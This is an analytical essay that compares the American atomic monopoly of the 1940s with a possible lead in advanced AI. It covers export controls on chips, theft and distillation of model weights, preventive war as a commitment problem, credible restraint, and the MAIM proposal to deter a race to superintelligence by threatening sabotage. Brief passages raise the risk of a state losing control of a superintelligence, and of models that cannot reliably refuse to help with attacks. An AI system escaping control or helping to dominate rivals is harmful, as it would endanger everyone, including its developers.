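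The United States kept its nuclear lead long after its monopoly ended. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only in November 1949 and for a third only at the end of December, when the United States had about 170 bombs. By 1953 the American total had passed 1,100. This lead did not stop Stalin from agreeing in January 1950 to support a North Korean invasion of the South, or China from entering the war against American troops later that year.

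### Why the bomb did not buy more

The shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation. A president with 13 bombs and a few dozen suitable aircraft could not credibly threaten to destroy a country as large as the Soviet Union. But the shortage was partly a choice. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces sent General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, a study of how many bombs it would need. Groves replied that the number was excessive, in a response that survives with the Army Air Forces' *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945). A government that meant to exploit its monopoly would have kept the factories running at a wartime pace. The shortage had eased by 1949, but Washington still issued no ultimatum.

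American officers also doubted that bombing alone would win a war. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated for the Joint Chiefs of Staff what would happen if every bomb in the Trojan plan reached its target. They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, some of which the Soviet Union could rebuild. They did not expect surrender. They thought the attack would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. They also thought it would not seriously hinder the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would slow the army later.

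The officers still recommended using the bomb early if war came, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly, but they regarded it as one part of a long war. American planners expected to lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had after 1942. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* expressed just as much doubt that an atomic attack would make Moscow ask for terms.

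Truman had a different objection. On 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. According to the diary of the commission's chairman, which Wellerstein quotes, Truman replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet he had refused.

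Truman's reluctance had limits. That September he tacitly approved the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which neither required nor ruled out the use of the bomb and left the decision to the president. He told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make that decision but would make it if necessary. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warned that in a war Americans might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because they would not accept casualties that it could prevent. Five years later Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, told his advisers that the taboo on atomic weapons somehow had to go.

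Truman's scruples help explain why the United States did not start a war while it had the monopoly, but they explain less about Stalin's behavior, because he could not count on them. Military doubts about what an atomic offensive could achieve seem more important in his case, because Soviet planners shared them. Holloway concludes from fragmentary evidence that in 1950 they too expected an American atomic offensive that would fail to defeat them and a Soviet advance that would drive the Western powers out of Europe. Threats are less effective against a government that expects to survive an attack and can do serious harm in return.

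### Whether the same limits would bind a leader in AI

The shortage would be less severe for a leader in AI, at least in software. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, so a state with one excellent AI hacker would soon have thousands. But a state would still have to manufacture AI-designed drones or interceptors, and might have no more of them in its first year than Truman had bombs.

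Leaders might also have fewer moral qualms about using AI. Truman recoiled from a weapon that killed whole cities, but disabling a rival's power grid or outgrowing its economy would trouble a leader much less. AI could therefore be easier to use for coercion than the bomb was, even if it did less damage.

Doubts about victory should apply to AI too, and in one respect more strongly. The officers of 1949 doubted that their plan would defeat a country with no nuclear weapons. A state leading in AI would face rivals that could destroy its cities, unless it had first worked out how to find their submarines, track their launchers and stop their missiles.

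The most important difference may be that AI can help to improve AI. An atomic bomb doesn't help its owner design a better one, so the American weapons the Soviet Union was trying to match improved only as fast as American scientists could improve them. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could widen into a lasting one. Even Horowitz and Kahn (2025), who argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear analogy misleads policymakers, accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. However, followers could also use AI to speed up their research, and could learn from whatever the leader published or sold. Whether the lead widens depends on whether AI speeds up the leader more than these advantages speed up the followers, and the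 1940s offer no evidence about that.

### Guessing how long a lead will last

A government that expects its monopoly to last two years rather than twenty has to use its advantage quickly or do without it. The Americans misjudged how long theirs would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. Groves gave three ranges in the autumn of 1945 alone, which together ran from five to twenty years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take about five years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eleven months later, in August 1949.

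People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium and, better than anyone, how hard the engineering was. He was right that shortages of uranium and industrial capacity would slow the Soviet programme more than physics would. He did not foresee that Stalin would impose the burden on a ruined country, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia. He also seems to have ignored what Soviet spies had learned, although he knew more about the spying than the other forecasters did.

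Gordin adds that the forecasters often meant different things by "having the bomb". Some meant knowing how to build one, others a first test or a usable stockpile. They seemed to agree because most of them said "five years", and many were still saying it years later. He sees the same problem in forecasts of AGI. Nobody has defined AGI precisely, and companies keep much of the evidence about it private. The Americans at least knew what they were waiting for and which country would build it.

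### How the bomb spread

Uranium mattered so much because a bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is fissile, so a country has to separate out that fraction or make plutonium in a reactor. Both require large plants, and neither has become easy. No country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

Espionage could not remove this bottleneck. Soviet agents at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed on so much about the plutonium bomb that the first Soviet device was close to a copy. This probably saved Stalin's scientists a year or two, but they still had to find the uranium and build the reactors. American control of known uranium deposits slowed them until prospectors discovered that the metal is fairly common.

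The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 based a bargain on the same bottleneck. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their civilian material. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which other members agreed to share, and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The bargain was unequal from the start, and many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of it. The treaty's members still extended it indefinitely in 1995.

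In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the lower number doesn't show that he misjudged the danger. It also doesn't show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone kept the number down, because most members had little wish for a bomb, and American protection made one less necessary for West Germany and Japan. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop programmes that might have produced one.

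The suppliers also learned from their mistakes. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. Horowitz and Kahn describe the whole non-proliferation regime as an export cartel that gives some countries access to nuclear materials and denies it to others. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere.

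### Chemicals that have ordinary uses

Chemical weapons have no bottleneck as narrow as fissile material. Their precursors, the chemicals they are made from, often have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes, is one reaction away from mustard gas. Phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make common plastics. Governments could not withhold such chemicals from everyone without closing much of their own industry.

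Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s by buying precursors and equipment from Western companies. When United Nations investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war in 1984, several governments tightened their export rules, but the rules differed, and a buyer refused in one country could try another. In 1985 Australia brought the supplier countries together to agree on common rules. The resulting Australia Group now has more than 40 members.

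The group has no treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. Its members agree on lists of chemicals and equipment, and each government requires its companies to get a licence before exporting anything on them. Most of the trade goes ahead, because officials mainly care who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to make. To stop buyers from taking a refused order to another member, a member that refuses a sale tells the others, who are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

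These controls can slow a weapons programme and alert intelligence agencies to it, but a determined buyer can get past them. China and Russia are not members. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought its chemicals inside Japan through front companies, so export controls did not apply to the purchases.

### The inputs to AI

An advanced AI model depends on at least five things that a leader might try to keep from its rivals.

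| Input | Can outsiders count it? | Can a rival steal it? | Can a rival copy it? | Can the leader withhold it? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Chips | Mostly | In limited numbers, by smuggling | Only over years | Yes, for now |
| Model weights | No | Yes | At once, given the file | Until theft or release |
| Algorithms | No | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| Skilled staff | Roughly | No, but it can hire them | Slowly, by training its own | In part |
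| Electricity | Yes | No | Yes, by building power stations | Not from a large country |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them or more, and the data centres that house them are visible from orbit. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge how few companies supply them. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A rival that obtains a chip cannot reproduce it without similar machines. But chips have so many civilian uses that owning them reveals little about the owner's plans, and a company can rent time on chips in another country without importing any.

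Model weights, the numbers that a training run produces, are stored in a computer file. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Soviet spies took drawings of the plutonium bomb but no plutonium, whereas a spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and it will be out of date once the owner trains a better one.

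New algorithms, the methods for designing and training models, resemble the physics of the bomb in that they are hard to keep secret for long. Researchers change jobs, and a competitor who learns only that something is possible will look for a way to do it. Better methods also let developers do more with scarce chips, which weakens the controls on chips.

Skilled people matter for the same reason. Both superpowers recruited German scientists after 1945. A government can restrict whom its companies hire and can bar a few employees with secret knowledge from working abroad, but a free country cannot easily stop the rest from leaving. Electricity is easy to measure and almost impossible to deny to a large state. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

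A leader in AI can therefore withhold chips for some years, but it can withhold the weights only as long as its security holds. The nuclear powers had an advantage because their most important input was hard to make and could not be sent over the internet.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A rival can learn a lot from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The teacher's owner may see only a customer who asks many questions.

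On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November, describes earlier private talks between the two governments, held in Chengdu in July. US Commerce Department officials warned there that some of this activity might be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

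Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, that show how ordinary the practice has become. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer said this attracts developers who are short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

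People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The documents show that Chinese developers distil American models, but not how good the Chinese models would be without distillation. A clearer test would be for American companies to keep their best models private for a year. If distillation is the main cause, the Chinese models should fall further behind.

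Under a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a leader could offer other countries the use of its AI while keeping the weights at home, much as nuclear exporters sell reactor fuel without selling enrichment plants. But those countries could use the model's answers to help train their own, a process called distillation, whereas buying fuel doesn't teach a country to enrich uranium. A distilled model falls short of the original's full abilities and still needs advanced chips. Even so, the leader would give up more of its advantage through this offer than nuclear exporters did by selling fuel.

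### Models that anyone can download

Many developers also publish their models' weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest models that American companies sell. They are further behind the most capable American models, which the leading companies have not released. Even a few months can mean a large gap in ability, given how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling.

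Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts such models with reactors, fuel and centrifuges, whose movement across borders intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing. It adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safety training by training it a little more on dangerous material.

Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who study nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, object to the analogy mainly because the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons). The nuclear powers sometimes helped an ally build a bomb, and Khan sold centrifuge designs, but no government or company ever made money by releasing the weapon to the public. AI companies normally do business by publishing or selling their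 models. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should therefore work on regulating AI at home before attempting international frameworks.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no input that governments can deny to others as they deny plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to build their own, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that anyone needs. Export controls can give the leader time, but they can't keep the technology from others. If open models a few months behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the most advanced chips will not prevent those uses.

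They also argue that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, since even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The American monopoly does not fit this claim well. Thirteen bombs did not make the Soviet Union obey, and American planners thought they needed hundreds. A crude bomb transforms the position of a state that wants to deter an invasion, as North Korea does, but a state that wants to dictate terms to a great power needs far more. For that purpose, quantity and quality mattered in nuclear weapons as they do in AI.

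Supporters of chip controls reply that the controls can be useful even if some chips get through. Khan's network did not make the Non-Proliferation Treaty worthless, and the Australia Group has never claimed to stop every shipment. The comparison with distillation also helps their case, because a Chinese company can learn from American models' answers and download open weights, but it needs chips to train on those answers and many more to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents at once. The US government evidently still thinks the controls are useful, since it announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026.

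The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need one capable model and a few chips, and open-weight models already put that within reach of many people. Chip controls can do little about this danger except delay the next generation of models. A state that wants a lead that would overturn the military balance needs an enormous amount of computing power, which is much harder to smuggle or hide. Chip controls might keep a rival from matching such a lead for a few years, until it can make comparable chips itself. That would be about as long as the American monopoly on the bomb lasted, and the rival would know roughly when the lead would end.

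## Why a rival might attack before it falls behind

A state that expects a rival to overtake it can try to keep up, or it can attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Strategists call attacking for this reason preventive war. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems imminent.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some peaceful settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it has become stronger. The rising state may sincerely offer generous terms, but later it will be able to demand better terms for itself, and no court or world government can stop it.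 The declining state knows this and discounts the promise.

Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even when each state knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Better intelligence would not prevent such a war, because the war does not result from misjudgment. The rising state could offer concessions now, but if the declining state expects to lose more later than the rising state can currently give, no offer is large enough. A slow shift is easier to manage, since a modest concession each year can make up for that year's change.

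### A two-period illustration

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. If the declining state fights now, it wins the prize for both periods with probability p and loses c by fighting, for an expected gain of 2p − c. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize today, worth 1, and it keeps only q tomorrow. No bargain works when 1 + q is less than 2p − c.

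Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and whoever wins a war today takes all of it on both days. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning now, would lose 0.2 to war damage, and would keep only 0.1 tomorrow if it waited. Fighting is worth 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. Waiting is worth at most 1.1, even if the rising state gives up everything today, so the declining state attacks. If the war damage is 1 instead, to represent nuclear retaliation, fighting is worth only 0.6 and a peaceful bargain is possible.

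With these numbers, war is no longer worthwhile once its expected cost passes 0.5. If a limited war costs 0.2 and a nuclear war costs 1, that happens when the chance of nuclear escalation is above 37.5 percent, so an attacker can be deterred without being certain of nuclear retaliation. A leader who thought the chance was lower might still attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state which feared an American superintelligence might take this risk, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories in the hope that Washington would also prefer to avoid a nuclear war.

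Peace is easier to keep when the shift in power is itself uncertain. In the earlier example with c at 0.2, the declining state keeps 0.8 tomorrow if power does not shift. If the probability of a shift is s, waiting is worth up to 1.8 − 0.7s. That is at least 1.4, the value of fighting, as long as s is below about 57 percent. A state can therefore think it more likely than not that it will be overtaken and still have no reason to attack.

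### Four nuclear programmes

In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war and if necessary fighting one. He knew that a Soviet bomb was coming, though nobody knew when. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but its army could overrun Western Europe, and in a 1948 letter Russell accepted that it probably would. The United States never tried his plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By 1958, when both sides had hydrogen bombs, Russell was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. His change of mind is roughly what the example predicts when c rises.

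Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell as a precedent for preventive action over AI, along with American thinking about China in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes and sabotage, but their information about the programme was incomplete. Satellites had photographed the test site at Lop Nur, yet analysts expected a plutonium bomb and misjudged the plant that was enriching uranium for the bomb China actually built. China could not hit the United States, but it could have attacked Taiwan or sent troops into Southeast Asia. The Soviet Union was also still formally its ally.

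A State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of attacking. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation. China tested the following month. The main restraint was the modest size of the expected shift, which corresponds to a fairly high q in the example.

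On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Israel knew exactly where the reactor was and roughly when it would start. Experts still dispute how useful it would have been for making a bomb while French technicians and international inspectors were monitoring it. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. Instead of rebuilding the reactor, Saddam Hussein put thousands of people to work on a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

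Iran's programme was the best documented of the four. Inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to bomb grade, though American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that it was not building a weapon. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, but it had no nuclear weapons. The strikes wrecked much of its enrichment equipment, and inspectors lost track of the uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and struck nuclear sites again, so the first campaign had evidently not been enough. Iraq hid its rebuilding for most of a decade, so it is too early to judge the second campaign.

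The two programmes that were attacked belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. The closest case involving a nuclear-armed target came in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

Osirak and the 2025 strikes also show that a successful raid may only delay a rival's program. The two-period example assumes that the side that wins today also keeps the prize tomorrow. If the defeated side might rebuild and become just as strong, a war with small losses is much less attractive. With the same numbers, waiting is the better choice if the chance of rebuilding is above about 43 percent. An AI developer could rebuild more easily than Iraq in some ways, because it can keep copies of a model's weights in many places, but it would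 still have to replace its chips.

### How likely an attack over AI is

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a superpower to treat a rival's large lead in AI as a national emergency and to disable the rival's project rather than wait for the rival to use it. They propose to turn this expectation into a standing policy of deterrence by sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view, starting from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people usually assume that superintelligence would give the winner decisive military power and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia understand it too, and have as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to build one. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this conclusion. The rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the case for racing. The project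 might stay secret, but that is unlikely for one of that size. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, which means that the United States might lose.

The opposite view comes from the research organisation RAND. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework for judging when a state might be tempted to go to war over AGI. The newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the paper's four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the different forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to q, p and c in the example. The fourth concerns what the rival would do with its new strength, since a state has less to fear from a stronger rival if it expects to be left alone.

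*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, applies these variables to three scenarios and puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Nuclear history fits this second finding, since in all four cases above the state that attacked or considered attacking already had the bomb. But those cases are little help in predicting whether China would attack a United States that was about to pull ahead, the scenario that most worries Katzke and Futerman. An American attack to preserve an AI monopoly would also differ from Osirak, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons unless the United States had already found a way to prevent it.

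Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and they doubt that an attack could eliminate the rival's programme. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept such a risk again to avoid a decisive disadvantage. They also worry that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

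A war over Taiwan would also lower the cost c, which includes only the harm an attack adds to what a state already expects. In peacetime, bombing a data centre would start a war between nuclear powers. If the two countries were already fighting, the same raid would add much less harm, and a government that had never seriously considered preventive war might add AI facilities to its list of targets.

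RAND's low estimate seems right for peacetime, as long as both sides can still retaliate, but it depends heavily on c. If a leader in AI came close to being able to disarm its rival, the rival would lose more by waiting, and the leader would have less to fear from striking first.

### How much a rival would see

Much of the disagreement is about what a rival could observe, and when. The kind of attack Hendrycks and colleagues expect requires a government that can recognise a dangerous lead before the leader can use it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* partly supports this assumption. It predicts that China will follow American AI development closely and says American security is unlikely to keep Chinese intelligence out, although many people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

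Data centres are easier to observe than the capabilities of the models inside them. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test within days by collecting radioactive dust, but no comparable signal would mark the arrival of AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

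Burdette and Demelash place more weight on how fast AI changes economies and armies than on when it is invented. If AI spreads slowly, the state that is behind has time to respond and less reason to panic. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Leaders could hold these expectations whether or not they were correct. Clark concludes from this that explaining the power of advanced AI to policymakers may make them more willing to attack.

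Rendall and colleagues think the dangerous moment would come if a rival could plainly see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The threat would then no longer seem like science fiction, and the rival would have little time to act. Even at the current pace of progress, a government that took six months to decide would face much more capable models than when it began.

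Secrecy would not make the situation safe. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about AGI could make preventive action more tempting, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps thinks the ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might think it would win. One side might enter a war without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

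Rumour could fill some of the gaps in what a rival knows. A CNAS report recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An AI-generated summary of the report on an OECD website was titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). An analyst in Beijing who saw that headline could easily mistake the proposed exercise for a plan to strike.

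A gradual shift that both sides can see is probably the safest, because it leaves time for concessions and for catching up. A sudden shift that the rival notices just before it is complete is the most dangerous. Governments can make themselves less vulnerable at that moment. Clark quotes the RAND paper's advice to build "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attacker could not stop AGI by destroying a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a whole strategy around resilience and recommend it whatever course AI takes. In the example, resilience lowers p but does not change q, the declining state's fear of what will happen to it later.

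### Promising not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address that fear by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call using AI this way "trampling" and a policy of not doing so "restraint". They recommend restraint on grounds of American self-interest, since a war with a near-equal power would badly harm the United States even if it won.

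The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that restrains the United States today may do little to restrain it once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. A trillion-dollar fine, for example, would matter less to a country whose economy had grown tenfold. The second is the type shift problem. A government's "type" is how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. That can change with an election or with the temptation of great power, so a rival that trusts the current president still has to consider the next one.

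In their formal model, the type shift problem has a threshold. Suppose the rival believes that the American government is restrained today but will turn aggressive with probability p by the time it has the advantage. (This p is different from the chance of victory in the earlier example.) Preventive war would do the rival harm c, and being trampled would do it greater harm, V. The rival refrains from attacking only if p is no greater than c/V. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when p is above 10 percent. If war would be nearly as bad as being trampled, which is plausible between nuclear powers, the rival would tolerate a much higher chance that the American government will turn aggressive.

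A government can make the promise more credible by sending a costly signal, either spending money now or committing itself to payments later. But Patell and Guest show that neither works if the government must pay regardless of what it later does. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, because peace gives it the chance to dominate everyone later. It would therefore pay the same amount to appear restrained.

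A useful signal therefore has to make betrayal unattractive even to an aggressive government. A public promise does this if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation may not be enough, because American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to an adversary and won, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States.

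Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and one large enough to restrain an aggressive government might be impossible to get through Congress.

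The stronger alternative, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, makes trampling impossible or very difficult. Developers might build AI that lacks the ability to design new weapons, or that refuses to help with an attack no matter who asks. But they cannot yet make their models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to confirm that the United States had no secret models without the restriction, and a model that could only do ordinary research might still produce inventions with military uses or help to build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. They admit that either side might fool the sensors, and think it would be easier to build a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace, since it only has to detect its own location.

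Another proposal would automatically shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, after an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty can depend on other governments to carry it out.

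The steps available now are much weaker. The United States could add respect for sovereignty to the guidance given to developers on how their models should behave, appoint officials with a record of caution, and give Congress more say over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. But the Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran in 2025. Patell and Guest discuss a bill to require consultation with Congress on significant conflicts, defined as those that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for such weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the weapons would soon exist.

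These measures would not reassure a government that was sure the United States would soon gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but Patell and Guest argue that real governments will be less certain. China might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain it, or that the United States would use it to threaten China's survival. If Chinese leaders thought each of these three things had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, they would put the danger at one in eight. A modest reassurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

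The promise also needs to hold only until the rival catches up or finds another source of security. This creates a trade-off for the United States, because export controls that lengthen its lead also mean China has to trust it for longer.

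## Whether threats of sabotage could deter a race to superintelligence

A rival that does not trust the leader's promises can try to stop the leader from gaining the advantage. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence strategy based on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They named the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

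### How the proposal works

Each great power would threaten to disable any rival AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, because the rival might use a superintelligence to subdue everyone else, or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. The main rivals are the United States and China, but Russia could take part too, since a country can sabotage a project that it could never build itself.

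The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Developers already use AI to help with their research, but that alone is not the trigger. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a developer that reached an intelligence recursion to pull far ahead, even if its rivals had been only months behind.

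The responses form an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage, then move to covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs, and then to open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could strike data centres or their power supply. The final step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for the think tank IAPS adds other options. A state might hire local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics across the continent.

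Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to sabotage today. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone makes it a policy, and partly a recommendation that they do so in an orderly way. States should explain which projects they would attack, talk regularly, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that they alarm rivals. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt hope to repeat the Cold War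 shift from the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly to the stability of MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last only for some years, until states can move to one that is easier to verify.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

The two schemes have similar names but work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|--|--|--|
| What is under threat | Whole cities | An AI project, and other targets higher up the ladder |
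| When a state carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival's project succeeds |
| Whether it can see the trigger | Usually, with satellites and radar | Partly, and mostly through spying |
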